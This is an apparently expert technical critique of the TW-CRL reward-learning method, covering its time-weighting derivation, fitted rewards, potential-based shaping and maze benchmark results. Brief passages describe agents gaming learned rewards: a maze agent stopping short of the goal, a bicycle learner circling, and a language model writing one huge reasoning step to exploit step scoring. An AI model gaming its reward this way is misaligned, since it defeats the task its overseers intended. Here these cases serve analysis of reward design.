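An agent avoids the traps for $t$ steps with probability $(1-p)^t$, so it is in a trap at step $t$ with probability $1 - (1-p)^t$. By the same reasoning, it is in a trap at step $T$ with probability $1 - (1-p)^T$. Since traps are permanent, every agent that is trapped at step $t$ is still trapped at step $T$. The probability of being trapped at both times is therefore just the probability of being trapped at step $t$. Dividing it by the probability of being trapped at the end gives

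$$P(s_t \in S_{\text{trap}} \mid s_T \in S_{\text{trap}}) = \frac{1 - (1-p)^t}{1 - (1-p)^T}.$$

This result is correct under the five assumptions but gives little reason to concentrate the weight on late states. With $p = 0.1$ and $T = 10$, the probability at step 5 is $0.41/0.65 = 0.63$. The curve rises fastest at the start and is never below $t/T$. If the agent is equally likely to enter a trap at any step, it tends to enter early and then spends the rest of the attempt inside.

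Li and colleagues replace $p$ with $f(t)$ to concentrate the weight near the end. They chose an exponential because they thought it fit their environments best. They also replace the denominator with 1, which gives the published weight.

For successes, goal states take the place of trap states. An agent that reaches the goal stays there until the attempt ends, so the same algebra gives the same weight. But a successful demonstration usually shows when the agent arrived. In a maze that rewards the agent only at the goal, the reward reveals at every step whether the agent is there, so the probability of being at the goal is known to be 0 before arrival and 1 afterwards. The time weight instead estimates this probability from the elapsed time.

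The fourth assumption does not take the agent's position into account. At any given step, the derivation assigns the same chance to an agent on B4, which can enter the pit at B5 in one move, and an agent on A3, which needs at least three. Any information about the pit's location has to come from comparing many attempts.

### Where the derivation fails

The expression $(1-p)^t$ gives the probability of avoiding the traps for $t$ steps only if the chance $p$ of entering one is the same at every step. If the chance changes with time, the probability is a product of different factors. Replacing $p$ with $f(t)$ applies the latest chance to every step so far. For $\alpha = 1$ and $T = 10$, $f$ gives a chance of entering a trap of 0.008% at step 1, 5% at step 7 and 13.5% at step 8, but at step 8 the published formula uses 13.5% for all eight steps.

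The correct probability is

$$P(s_t \in S_{\text{trap}} \mid s_T \in S_{\text{trap}}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1 - f(i)\big).$$

Because $f(T) = 1$, an agent that has avoided the traps until the last step is certain to enter one then. The probability of being trapped at step $T$ is therefore 1, so no denominator is needed here.

The published formula always gives a weight at least as large as the correct one. Since $f$ increases with time, $1 - f(t)$ is the smallest factor in the product, so raising it to the power $t$ gives a result no larger than the true product. The next table shows the difference for $\alpha = 1$ and $T = 10$. Its middle column lists the formula's values when $f(t)$ replaces $p$ in both places and the denominator is kept.

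| Step | Chance $f(t)$ | With denominator | Published weight | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.135 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.368 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At step 8, the published weight is 0.69, but the correct probability is 0.20. The error is smaller when $\alpha$ is small because the chance then varies less over the attempt. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the published weight at step 5 is 0.91 and the correct probability is 0.71.

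The denominator makes an even larger difference. *TW-CRL* writes the formula with $f(t)$ in both the numerator and the denominator, but then treats the denominator as roughly 1. This is accurate near the end of an attempt, but at step 5 the denominator is only 0.065. When $f(t)$ is small, the numerator is close to $t f(t)$ and the denominator is close to $T f(t)$, so the weight is close to $t/T$. With $\alpha = 1$, the unsimplified formula therefore gives weights that rise almost in a straight line. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $f(t)$ soon becomes too large for this approximation, and the weight at step 5 is 0.91 with or without the denominator. The unsimplified formula is also wrong as a probability, for the same reason as before, but with $\alpha = 1$ it would have produced a dense reward.

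The condition $f(T) = 1$ makes more sense if $f$ is the chance of entering a trap among attempts known to fail than if $f$ describes the environment. If $f$ described the environment, every attempt would end in a trap and success would be impossible. Among failed attempts, an agent still free before the last step must enter a trap at that step, because the derivation assumes that the last state is a trap. However, a chance that reaches 1 at the end requires the product formula.

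Li and colleagues also describe the weight as the probability of entering a goal or trap state "in that timestep", but the derivation gives the probability of having entered by then. Subtracting the previous step's value from the current one gives the probability of entering at step $t$. The difference matters for assigning blame, because the mistake usually happens at or just before the entry, and later states only show that the agent is still trapped.

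The published weight can still be useful, because it increases with time and a weight doesn't have to be a probability to help training. But the derivation doesn't support the curve's particular shape, so the evidence for that shape has to come from experiments.

### How $\alpha$ and $T$ change the weight

In the first version, a state halfway through an attempt gets the same weight whether the horizon is 10 or 1,000. In the later version, $\alpha$ multiplies the step number itself, so the same $\alpha$ can produce very different curves at different horizons.

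When $\alpha T$ is large, the chance of entering a trap $j$ steps before the end is close to $e^{-\alpha j}$. The weight there is roughly

$$w(T - j) \approx 1 - \exp\big(-(T - j)\,e^{-\alpha j}\big),$$

and it falls to one half at about

$$j \approx \frac{\ln(T/0.69)}{\alpha}.$$

For $T = 300$ and $\alpha = 2$, the halfway point is three steps before the end. Making the horizon ten times longer adds only about one step to that distance, because $T$ appears inside a logarithm. Dividing $\alpha$ by ten instead moves the halfway point to about 30 steps before the end.

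A very small $\alpha$ causes the opposite problem. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $f(t)$ approaches $t/T$ and the weight approaches $1 - (1 - t/T)^t$. With a horizon of 300, the weight passes one half at step 15 and reaches 0.96 at step 30, so the remaining 270 states get nearly the same label.

Only a narrow range of $\alpha$ makes the weight rise in the middle of a long attempt. For $T = 300$, $\alpha = 0.036$ gives a weight of 0.07 at step 100, 0.49 at step 150 and 0.91 at step 180. This $\alpha$ is less than a fiftieth of the value used for the mazes. Performance depends heavily on $\alpha$, which has to be tuned separately for each task.

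### The published settings

The experiments cover three mazes, two robot-arm tasks (PandaReach and PandaPush), a car that has to climb a hill (MountainCar), a simulated person who has to stand up (HumanStand) and a four-legged robot (Ant). The table gives the published $\alpha$ and $T$ for each task. It also shows how many states in one attempt have a weight above 0.05, first with the published formula and then with the correct product.

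| Task | $\alpha$ | $T$ | Above 0.05, published | Above 0.05, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Maze, TrapMaze-v1, TrapMaze-v2 | 2 | 300 | 5 | 2 |
| PandaReach | 2 | 50 | 4 | 2 |
| PandaPush | 2 | 100 | 4 | 2 |
| MountainCar | 1 | 999 | 10 | 4 |
| HumanStand, Ant | 0.1 | 1,000 | 98 | 54 |

In the mazes, only five of the 301 states in an attempt get a weight above 0.05. Counting back from the last state, their weights are 1.00, 1.00, 0.996, 0.52 and 0.09. The weight is 0.013 five steps before the end and less than one millionth ten steps before it. Correcting the derivation makes the labels even sparser, with the last three states getting 1, 0.15 and 0.02 in the same order.

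These numbers are hard to reconcile with the dense reward that the abstract of *TW-CRL* promises. A summary on the research group's website, *Learning Better Rewards by Understanding Failure Over Time*, also says that time weighting makes the reward signal denser. Yet *TW-CRL* attributes the method's wider exploration to the fact that "only states close to the terminal state are assigned high weights". This avoids rewarding or punishing early states that had little to do with the outcome, but it also leaves those states with almost no signal. The learned reward can still cover more of the maze than a single attempt suggests, because attempts end in different places and the network generalises to nearby states. Along any one route, however, the labels give the agent almost no indication of whether it is getting closer to the goal.

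The weights also fit the trap mazes poorly when read as probabilities. In these mazes, an agent can enter a trap early and cannot get out. If it enters at step 10, the remaining 291 states of the attempt are all trap states, each with a true probability of 1, but the published weight is below 0.05 for 286 of them. The published weight implies that about half of all failed agents enter the trap in the last three of 300 steps. The correct product is more extreme, with about 85% entering at the last step. Such timing might suit a task that becomes more dangerous as it goes on, but a fixed pit near the start of a maze is most dangerous when the agent first passes it.

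According to the group's website summary, weighting late states lets the reward focus on the "decision points that actually determine outcomes". But in this example, the decision happened just before step 10, when the agent could still have turned away, and nothing it does in the last five steps can change the result.

The derivation is less well justified for tasks without a clear final success. Li and colleagues divide attempts at such tasks into successes and failures by setting a threshold on the return, so an attempt can count as a failure because it scored slightly too little throughout, without entering anything like a trap. The time weight is still largest at the end, but the absorbing chain no longer provides a reason for this.

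### Does training measure time in steps?

The settings would make more sense if training measured time as a fraction of the horizon, as the first version did. In the later formula, $t$ could be rescaled in either of two places, with different results. The table shows the weights for $\alpha = 2$ and $T = 300$.

| Step | As published | $t/T$ inside $f$ only | $t/T$ in $f$ and in the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
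| 25 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 75 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 150 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 240 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 270 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rescaling only inside $f$ gives most states a weight close to 1, which is almost the same as labelling every state in a success +1 and every state in a failure −1. Li and colleagues tested that labelling as an alternative to see whether time weighting helps. Rescaling in both places makes the weights rise gradually, with about two thirds of the states above 0.05. This would give a dense reward, for which $\alpha = 2$ would be a sensible setting.

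The MountainCar setting suggests that the public code doesn't evaluate the formula exactly as printed. With $\alpha = 1$ and $T = 999$, the denominator of $f$ contains $e^{999}$. Calculating this directly would overflow standard double-precision arithmetic, which can only hold numbers up to about $e^{709}$. Rescaling time would avoid this, but so would multiplying the numerator and denominator by $e^{-\alpha T}$, which leaves the weights unchanged.

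The published maps of the learned reward don't show which label formula was used. In TrapMaze-v1, the colour scales for TW-CRL run from −62.5 to 55 at the first training stage shown, from −87 to 63 at the second and from −55 to 62.5 at the end. A network that fits labels between −1 and 1 should produce values close to that range, and even the first version's labels, with $k = 1$, never exceed 2.72 in size. Either the maps show a rescaled reward, or the labels used in training were much larger than either formula gives.

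## How TW-CRL turns weighted labels into a reward and a policy

TW-CRL learns its reward by regression. A neural network $r$, whose only input is the state $s_t$, learns to predict the labels, which are $+w(t)$ in successful attempts and $-w(t)$ in failed ones. The AAAI version of *TW-CRL* uses the mean squared error over all $N$ states in the data:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\tau \in D^+}\sum_{s_t \in \tau}\big(r(s_t) - w(t)\big)^2 + \sum_{\tau \in D^-}\sum_{s_t \in \tau}\big(r(s_t) + w(t)\big)^2\Big].$$

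Here $D^+$ is the set of successful attempts and $D^-$ is the set of failed ones. The method is "contrastive" only in that it gives the two sets labels of opposite sign. Unlike T-REX, it never compares one attempt with another.

### The training loop

Training alternates between the reward and the policy:

1. Start with the expert's successful demonstrations. There are no failures yet.
2. Label every state in the data and fit the reward network.
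3. Train the policy to collect as much of the network's reward as possible.
4. Run the policy, sort the new attempts into successes and failures, and add them to the data.
5. Go back to step 2 until training converges.

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can do step 3. Li and colleagues use TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. In TD3, one network (the actor) chooses actions and two others (the critics) each estimate the future return. A single critic tends to overestimate, so TD3 trains on the lower of the two estimates. It updates the actor once for every two critic updates. The discount factor is 0.99, and the reward network has three hidden layers of 128 units. For PandaPush, the actor first learns from the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.

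The policy trains on the learned reward alone. The task's own reward serves only to sort attempts into successes and failures.

TD3 also reuses old experience from a buffer of up to a million steps. The learned reward changes every time the network is refitted, so any rewards stored in the buffer go out of date unless the program recomputes them. The pseudocode in *TW-CRL* doesn't specify whether to recompute them. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, finds that theory gives only limited guidance on how changing reward signals interact with such buffers.

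### The fitted reward is an average

Suppose a state $s$ occurs $n$ times in the data, with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Its share of the loss is proportional to $\sum_i (r(s) - y_i)^2$. The derivative with respect to $r(s)$ is proportional to $\sum_i (r(s) - y_i)$, which is zero when

$$r(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i.$$

The best-fitting reward for a state is therefore the average of its signed labels. If successes visit the state $n_+$ times with average weight $\bar w_+$, and failures visit it $n_-$ times with average weight $\bar w_-$, then

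$$r(s) = \frac{n_+ \bar w_+ - n_- \bar w_-}{n_+ + n_-}.$$

This is exact if the network can give each state its own value. In a continuous maze, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same position, so the network in effect averages over nearby positions.

### A corridor with a fork

Take a corridor that forks, with $T = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$. The agent reaches the fork at step 3. One branch leads through two cells to the goal, and the other drops straight into a pit. A successful attempt reaches the goal at step 6 and stays there. A failed attempt falls into the pit at step 4 and stays there.

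The goal's labels are the weights for steps 6 to 10, so its reward is

$$\frac{0.105 + 0.300 + 0.687 + 0.984 + 1}{5} = 0.62.$$

The pit's labels also include steps 4 and 5, whose weights are only 0.010 and 0.033, and its reward is −0.45. The fork gets +0.0026 from the success and −0.0026 from the failure, which cancel.

The table compares these rewards with those from constant labels of +1 and −1, first for one failure per success and then for three.

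| State | Time-weighted, 1 to 1 | Time-weighted, 3 to 1 | Constant, 1 to 1 | Constant, 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0 | −0.001 | 0 | −0.5 |
| First cell towards the goal | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Second cell towards the goal | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1 | 1 |
| Pit | −0.45 | −0.45 | −1 | −1 |

With constant labels, the two cells before the goal are worth as much as the goal. An agent could stop on the first of them and collect the same return as one that reached the goal. With time-weighting, the goal is worth about 19 times as much as the cell next to it.

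### Three failures for every success

The fork shows the main benefit of time-weighting. Every success has to pass through it, but with three failures per success, constant labels give it $(1 - 3)/4 = -0.5$. The start and the corridor before the fork get the same penalty. Time-weighting keeps all of these states near zero because their labels are tiny.

Training can easily reach such ratios. In the trap mazes, it begins with 35 successful demonstrations, so 105 failed attempts without a new success would give three failures per success.

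A penalty on the fork doesn't necessarily change the best policy. Here the rewards for the three steps up to the fork total −1.5 and those for the remaining seven total 7, so the agent should still head for the goal. But suppose the fork comes at step 6 and only 2 attempts in 100 succeed. Constant labels give each shared state −0.96, so the six steps to the fork total −5.76, while the four steps after it total at most 4. If there is a side room near the start with a predicted reward of 0, the agent does better to wait there for the whole attempt. With time-weighting, the same six steps total about −0.14 and the last four total 2.97.

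Time-weighting is not the only remedy. The first version of *TW-CRL* writes the loss in two ways and treats them as equal. One averages over all states together, and the other averages over successes and failures separately and adds the results. They are different losses. In the second, with three failures per success and attempts of equal length, each failed state counts a third as much as a successful one. The fork's reward is then zero even with constant labels. The pseudocode and the AAAI version use the single average, and the ablation compares time-weighting only with plain constant labels. It therefore can't show how much of the improvement a balanced loss would have achieved. (Balancing would still leave the goal and the cells before it with equal rewards.)

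### Traps entered early

The drawback of time-weighting is that a trap entered early gets a smaller average penalty, because it collects many small labels from the middle of the attempt. The table compares different steps at which the failed attempt enters the pit.

| Step of entry | Average label | Steps in the pit | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.31 | 10 | −3.12 |
| 4 | −0.45 | 7 | −3.12 |
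| 8 | −0.89 | 3 | −2.67 |

The totals differ much less than the averages because an agent that falls into a pit early also stays there longer. An agent that plans over the whole attempt still has good reason to avoid the early pit.

But this relies on the network predicting small values accurately. With the published maze settings, $\alpha = 2$ and $T = 300$, the weights in an attempt add up to only 3.63. A pit entered at step 10 gets an average label of −0.012, and one entered at step 290 gets −0.33. An error of little more than 0.01 in the network's output could cancel the early pit's penalty. The goal has the same problem, since its average label is only 0.018 if successes reach it at step 100.

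### Is it the probability of the goal minus that of a trap?

*TW-CRL* aims for a reward proportional to $P(s \in S_{\text{goal}}) - P(s \in S_{\text{trap}})$. To show that the labels achieve this, the first version sets the derivative of the loss to zero and obtains

$$r(s) = \frac{N_{\text{goal}}\,P(s \in S_{\text{goal}}) - N_{\text{trap}}\,P(s \in S_{\text{trap}})}{N_{\text{goal}} + N_{\text{trap}}},$$

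where $N_{\text{goal}}$ and $N_{\text{trap}}$ are the numbers of states in successful and failed attempts. If the numbers are equal, the reward is half the intended difference. If they are unequal, the paper argues, it still approximates the difference, up to a scaling factor.

This last step is wrong because a scaling factor would multiply both terms by the same number, while unequal numbers of failed and successful states also change the balance between the terms. Suppose the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. With equal numbers of failed and successful states, the reward is +0.1. With three failed states for every successful one, it is $(0.6 - 1.2)/4 = -0.15$, and the agent would avoid a state it should seek out.

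The formula also uses totals for the whole data set, whereas the fitted average for a state depends on visits to that state. Only successes visit the goal, so its reward in the corridor stays at 0.62 however many failures the agent adds. The formula would reduce it to 0.15 with three failures per success. Imbalance only affects states that both successes and failures visit. Time-weighting keeps this effect small if the visits come early, as at the fork, but a state that all four attempts visit at step 9 would get a reward of −0.49, almost the same as with constant labels.

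The research group's summary, *Learning Better Rewards by Understanding Failure Over Time*, describes the target differently, as the probability of success minus the probability of failure. At the fork, with three failures per success, this difference is $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$. Constant labels produce the same value, because their average is the share of visits from successes minus the share from failures. This average is also SASR's success rate, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. TW-CRL's reward of about zero fits the paper's description better, because the fork is neither a goal nor a trap.

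### A reward or an estimate of progress?

Most IRL methods look for a reward that explains the expert's choices. Ng and Russell require the expert's policy to be optimal under the reward, and maximum causal entropy IRL adjusts the reward until the resulting policy matches the demonstrations. TW-CRL's loss contains no actions or transitions, and minimizing it involves no planning. The demonstrations may be optimal under the learned reward, but the loss doesn't require this.

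A slow success can break the connection. Suppose the corridor has a third branch that also reaches the goal six moves from the start. A second demonstrator waits at the start for four steps, then takes this branch, reaching its last cell, V, at step 9 and the goal at step 10. V's only label is 0.98, while the goal's average over both successes is $(3.076 + 1)/6 = 0.68$.

V is now worth more than the goal. An agent that reaches V at step 5 and stays there collects 5.90 in reward from then on, while one that moves on to the goal collects 4.38. The best policy under the learned reward therefore stops at V, one move short of the goal, although neither demonstrator stopped there.

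The training loop can repair this mistake. If the agent stops at V, its attempt fails, and V gets six negative labels for steps 5 to 10. Its average falls to −0.30, which makes the goal a better place to be than V. New failures therefore correct rewards that were too high, as well as adding examples of traps. But the correction goes too far, because V is a harmless cell on a good route. Each later success that passes V at step 5 adds a label of only +0.03, so bringing V's average back above zero would take 65 such successes.

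The learned reward also resembles an estimate of progress. Along the original successful route, it rises from almost zero at the fork to 0.01, 0.03 and finally 0.62. The estimate is crude with these settings, because most of the rise comes at the last move.

Rewarding an agent for the change in its estimated progress usually works better than rewarding the estimate itself. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues this for language models that learn to reason in steps. It recommends rewarding each step by its advantage, which measures how much the step raises the chance of a correct answer. A value function would instead give a high score to any step taken from a promising position, even a useless one. TimeRewarder (Liu et al.) also rewards change, using the predicted distance between one frame and the next. TW-CRL gives the full score of the current state as the reward at every step, which is why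 the agent collects so much reward by standing still on V.

Adding up scores also makes the total depend on the number of steps. *Stop Summation* (2025), another paper on training language models to reason, describes a method of normalising step scores that penalised responses with more steps. The model learned to write one extremely long step, which defeated the purpose of scoring steps separately. TW-CRL avoids this problem in the mazes, where every attempt has the same horizon.

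### When an added reward is safe

The standard way to reward change is potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the task's own reward, where $\Phi(s)$ is the potential of state $s$. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this never changes which policy is optimal. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may favor a policy that is suboptimal for the original task.

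Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains the condition in terms of loops. If the agent returns to where it started, the shaping rewards it collected give it no net benefit. Other added rewards can give the agent a net benefit for completing a loop. Bahrpeyma recounts a well-known example from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for making progress on a bicycle. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly without reaching its destination.

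TW-CRL's reward fails the test whenever the agent can stand still. Suppose the reward for arriving in state $s'$ is $r(s')$, and that some potential produces it. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ and staying in $s'$ both pay $r(s')$, so

$$r(s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s').$$

It follows that $\Phi(s) = \Phi(s')$. This holds for every pair of neighbouring states, so in a connected maze the potential and the reward are both constant. A constant reward $c$ qualifies, with the potential $c/(\gamma - 1)$, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. But a reward that distinguishes the goal from a pit can't be constant, so it doesn't qualify.

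A reward that fails the condition can still lead to a good policy, but there is no general guarantee that it will. In the original corridor, TW-CRL's reward sends the agent to the goal by the shortest route. The third branch gives a case where the reward leads to a bad policy.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to TW-CRL in its present form. It compares a task's reward with the same reward plus an added term, whereas TW-CRL replaces the task's reward during policy training. Bahrpeyma treats replacement as a separate class, for which preserving the optimal policy isn't defined unless an explicit construction links the new reward to the old one. Li and colleagues propose adding the learned reward to the environment's own as future work, and the theorem would matter for that extension.

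Simply adding the two would not be safe. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 once, when the agent reaches the goal. Without discounting, an agent that moves on from V collects $4.38 + 1 = 5.38$, still less than the 5.90 it gets for staying.

### Using the learned reward as a potential

A safer option is to use TW-CRL's output as the potential, so that the agent is rewarded for moving to a better state and not for remaining in one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward would be about $-0.44$ for falling from the fork into the pit, about $+0.58$ for stepping from the second branch cell to the goal, and about $-0.01$ for each step spent staying on V.

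One difficulty remains, because attempts end. As *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) explains, shaping changes the return of an attempt with $H$ steps by

$$\gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Unlike the start state's potential, the last state's potential depends on the policy. In the corridor, an attempt that ends on V would still gain 0.28 more from shaping than one that ends at the goal. That is less than the discounted reward for reaching the goal, so the agent would still choose the goal, but with a smaller task reward it could choose V.

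The usual fix is to set the potential of the last state to zero, whether the attempt ended naturally or ran out of time. Müller and Kudenko point out that the guarantee requires this. But if the task gives a reward only at the goal, all attempts that miss the goal then have the same return, according to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023). This matters for learning from failures, because an attempt that ends in the pit scores no worse than one that ends next to the goal. The 2023 paper gives up the zero potential, and with it the guarantee, to make learning faster.

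Shaping can still help when all failures have equal returns, because it changes when the agent receives the reward. The agent is penalized as soon as it enters the pit but receives the offsetting reward only at the end. Wiewiora proved that, for Q-learning and similar algorithms, shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates of future reward. A good potential therefore helps the agent learn faster, and if the potential is bad, the agent can correct its estimates with more experience.

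However, a potential can't create the incentive to finish at the goal, which, as Müller and Kudenko stress, has to come from the task's own reward. If TW-CRL used its output as a potential and still left out the task's reward, every policy would have the same return from a given start. To benefit from the guarantee, TW-CRL would have to put the task's sparse reward back into policy training.

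## What the maze experiments found

No theorem guarantees that an agent trained on TW-CRL's reward will head for the goal, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments. Three of the eight test tasks are mazes, which suit the method well because an agent either reaches the goal or doesn't, and because two of the mazes contain traps. TW-CRL had the highest average return in all three.

### The three mazes

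Li and colleagues adapted a standard simulator, documented in Farama's *Point Maze*. Its U-Maze is a bent corridor of seven cells, with three in a row, one below the last of these, and three more leading back. The two ends are two cells apart in a straight line, with a wall between them, and six cells apart along the corridor. An agent rewarded for getting physically closer to the goal could therefore end up pressing against the wall. The agent is a ball, which each action pushes with a force in the original simulator but moves directly in the adapted mazes, so there is no momentum to control.

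TrapMaze-v1 and TrapMaze-v2 add trap states in the strict sense, which hold the agent for the rest of the attempt whatever it does. TrapMaze-v1 also has a gap in a wall that can serve as a shortcut. TrapMaze-v2 is similar but has no gap, so the agent has to learn the longer route.

The experiments used five successful demonstrations for U-Maze and 35 for each trap maze. All of them end in the same cell, although the goal's exact position within that cell varies between attempts. In TrapMaze-v1, every demonstration follows the main path rather than the shortcut.

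### What the return counts

The simulator's sparse reward is 1 at every step on which the ball is within half a metre of the goal, and 0 otherwise. In *TW-CRL*, an agent that reaches the goal stays there until the attempt ends. If the adapted mazes keep the sparse reward, which fits the paper's description of its tasks, the return is simply the number of steps spent at the goal. (The simulator also offers a dense reward that falls off with distance. With that setting, even a lost agent would collect something, and the calculations below would only be approximate.)

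An appendix limits attempts in U-Maze to 100 steps, but the table of settings gives a horizon of 300. The limit of 100 can't be right for the published results, because TW-CRL's return on U-Maze is 273 and the reward per step is at most 1. The returns are also undiscounted. With the training discount of 0.99, even 300 steps at the goal would total only about 95.

If a share $p$ of attempts succeed, and those attempts reach the goal at step $\bar t$ on average, then

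$$\text{average return} = p\,(300 - \bar t).$$

The return therefore depends on both how often the agent reaches the goal and how quickly it does so. An average of 64 could come from an agent that always reaches the goal but needs 236 steps, or from one that needs 60 steps and succeeds about a quarter of the time. Success rates would distinguish these cases, and the first version of the paper reported them for TW-CRL. The last column here follows from the formula, assuming that the returns and success rates come from the same attempts.

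| Maze | Average return, first version | Success rate | Implied arrival step |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Maze | 242 | 0.91 | 34 |
| TrapMaze-v1 | 242 | 0.94 | 43 |
| TrapMaze-v2 | 208 | 0.89 | 66 |

In TrapMaze-v2, the agent fell 92 points short of a perfect 300. It lost 33 to failed attempts and 59 to travel time, some of which no agent could avoid.

### Final returns

The AAAI version compares TW-CRL with six other methods. GAIL, AIRL, maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt) and MERIT, a 2025 method that updates its reward during an attempt, learn from successful demonstrations. ICRL, from 2024, uses suboptimal demonstrations, and SASR rewards states according to how often attempts through them have succeeded. The table gives the average final return over five runs, with standard deviations.

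| Method | U-Maze | TrapMaze-v1 | TrapMaze-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TW-CRL | 273 ± 1 | 253 ± 9 | 201 ± 7 |
| SASR | 193 ± 78 | 196 ± 33 | 64 ± 27 |
| AIRL | 208 ± 18 | 160 ± 11 | 49 ± 20 |
| GAIL | 139 ± 20 | 159 ± 26 | 114 ± 50 |
| MaxEnt | 161 ± 41 | 130 ± 19 | 78 ± 30 |
| ICRL | 174 ± 25 | 108 ± 37 | 73 ± 26 |
| MERIT | 195 ± 19 | 51 ± 44 | 69 ± 21 |

TW-CRL beats the best competing method in each maze, leading AIRL by 65 points on U-Maze, SASR by 57 on TrapMaze-v1 and GAIL by 87 on TrapMaze-v2. Five runs is a small sample, but these leads are about 8, 3.7 and 3.8 times their standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them.

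TW-CRL's runs also vary much less. SASR's standard deviation of 78 on U-Maze probably means some runs went well and at least one went badly. For instance, four runs at 230 and one at 40 would produce nearly the same average and spread.

It is less clear how much time-weighting contributed to TW-CRL's leads, because the methods don't learn from the same information. GAIL, AIRL and MaxEnt use only the demonstrations, not whether their own attempts reached the goal. TW-CRL also sorts every new attempt into successes and failures, which provides a lot of extra information in a maze where most early attempts fail. SASR uses the outcomes of its own attempts too, but its original form uses no demonstrations, while TW-CRL has up to 35. A better comparison would be a method that used both kinds of information but ignored time.

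IRLF is such a method, but *TW-CRL* doesn't include it as a baseline. *TW-CRL* mentions it only as related work and criticises it for not fully analysing failure patterns. IRLF's planning step is awkward to use in a continuous maze, but an adapted form, such as Pan and colleagues' neural-network version, would have made a comparison feasible.

Plain TD3, the reinforcement learning algorithm that TW-CRL builds on, is missing from the AAAI version's main table too. In the first version, TD3 without demonstrations scored 227 on U-Maze, which is 15 points below TW-CRL's score in that version and higher than any of the six baselines in the table above. The baseline scores come from a different version, so small differences mean little. Still, U-Maze appears easy enough for an agent to do well without demonstrations, which makes the trap mazes the more informative test. Beating methods that do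 worse than plain TD3 is also weak evidence for a new reward.

### What changed between the versions

The first version's weight rises over the whole attempt, while the AAAI version's stays close to zero until the last few steps in the mazes. TW-CRL's scores changed as follows:

| Maze | First version | AAAI version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Maze | 242 | 273 | +31 |
| TrapMaze-v1 | 242 | 253 | +11 |
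| TrapMaze-v2 | 208 | 201 | −7 |

Better reliability can't explain all of the improvement on U-Maze. An agent that arrived at step 34, as the first version's figures imply, would score only 266 even if it never failed. To score 273, an agent has to arrive by step 27 on average and succeed in at least 91% of attempts.

On TrapMaze-v2, the hardest of the three mazes, the score fell slightly. The drop is about the size of the standard deviation between runs, so the new curve didn't help there, but the result doesn't show that it did harm. *TW-CRL* suggests that time weights are particularly useful in complex tasks, but the change of curve brought its largest gain in the simplest maze. Other details of training may have changed along with the formula, and no published experiment compares the two curves under the same conditions.

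I would not read much into the exact curve on this evidence.

Two very different weightings produced similar scores in the trap mazes, which suggests that favouring late states matters more than how steeply the weight rises.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the maze results. The research group's summary, *Learning Better Rewards by Understanding Failure Over Time*, adds no new measurements. Naranjo-Campos and colleagues ran TW-CRL independently, but on a pendulum and a robot arm rather than in mazes. The code is public, and a replication wouldn't need much computing. One run takes 4 to 24 hours on a single graphics processor, so five runs in each maze would take 60 to 360 hours.

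### Goals in other cells

Another experiment in TrapMaze-v1 used demonstrations with the goal in a single cell, then varied where the goal could appear during training and testing. The goal could be in that cell only, in any of three cells, or in any of the 13 cells other than the start and the traps. The main text compares TW-CRL with four methods, and an appendix adds TD3, AIRL and MaxEnt.

| Method | 1 cell | 3 cells | 13 cells |
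|---|---|---|---|
| TW-CRL | 253 | 240 | 221 |
| TD3 | 196 (doubtful) | 169 | 168 |
| SASR | 196 | 151 | 123 |
| ICRL | 108 | 40 | 90 |
| MERIT | 51 | 96 | 68 |
| AIRL | 160 | 74 | 58 |
| GAIL | 159 | 60 | 55 |
| MaxEnt | 130 | 73 | 50 |

TD3's score for one cell, 196.28 ± 32.89, is doubtful because it is identical to SASR's. Two different algorithms are very unlikely to agree that closely over five runs, so one entry is probably a copy of the other. If SASR's entry is the copy, the main table also has the wrong score for the best baseline on TrapMaze-v1. MERIT's results contain a smaller error, since the same average of 51.20 has a standard deviation of 43.68 in one table and 50.95 in another. SASR's standard deviation for three cells is also 50.95.

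When the goal could appear in 13 cells instead of one, TW-CRL lost 13% of its return, while SASR lost 37% and GAIL lost 65%. *TW-CRL* concludes that its learned reward can adapt to unseen goal locations. These locations are missing from the demonstrations, but the agent trains with goals in all 13 cells, and each time it reaches one, it adds a new success to the reward network's data. The experiment therefore shows that TW-CRL can keep learning when its demonstrations cover only part of the task. It doesn't test whether a reward learned for one goal works for another without further training.

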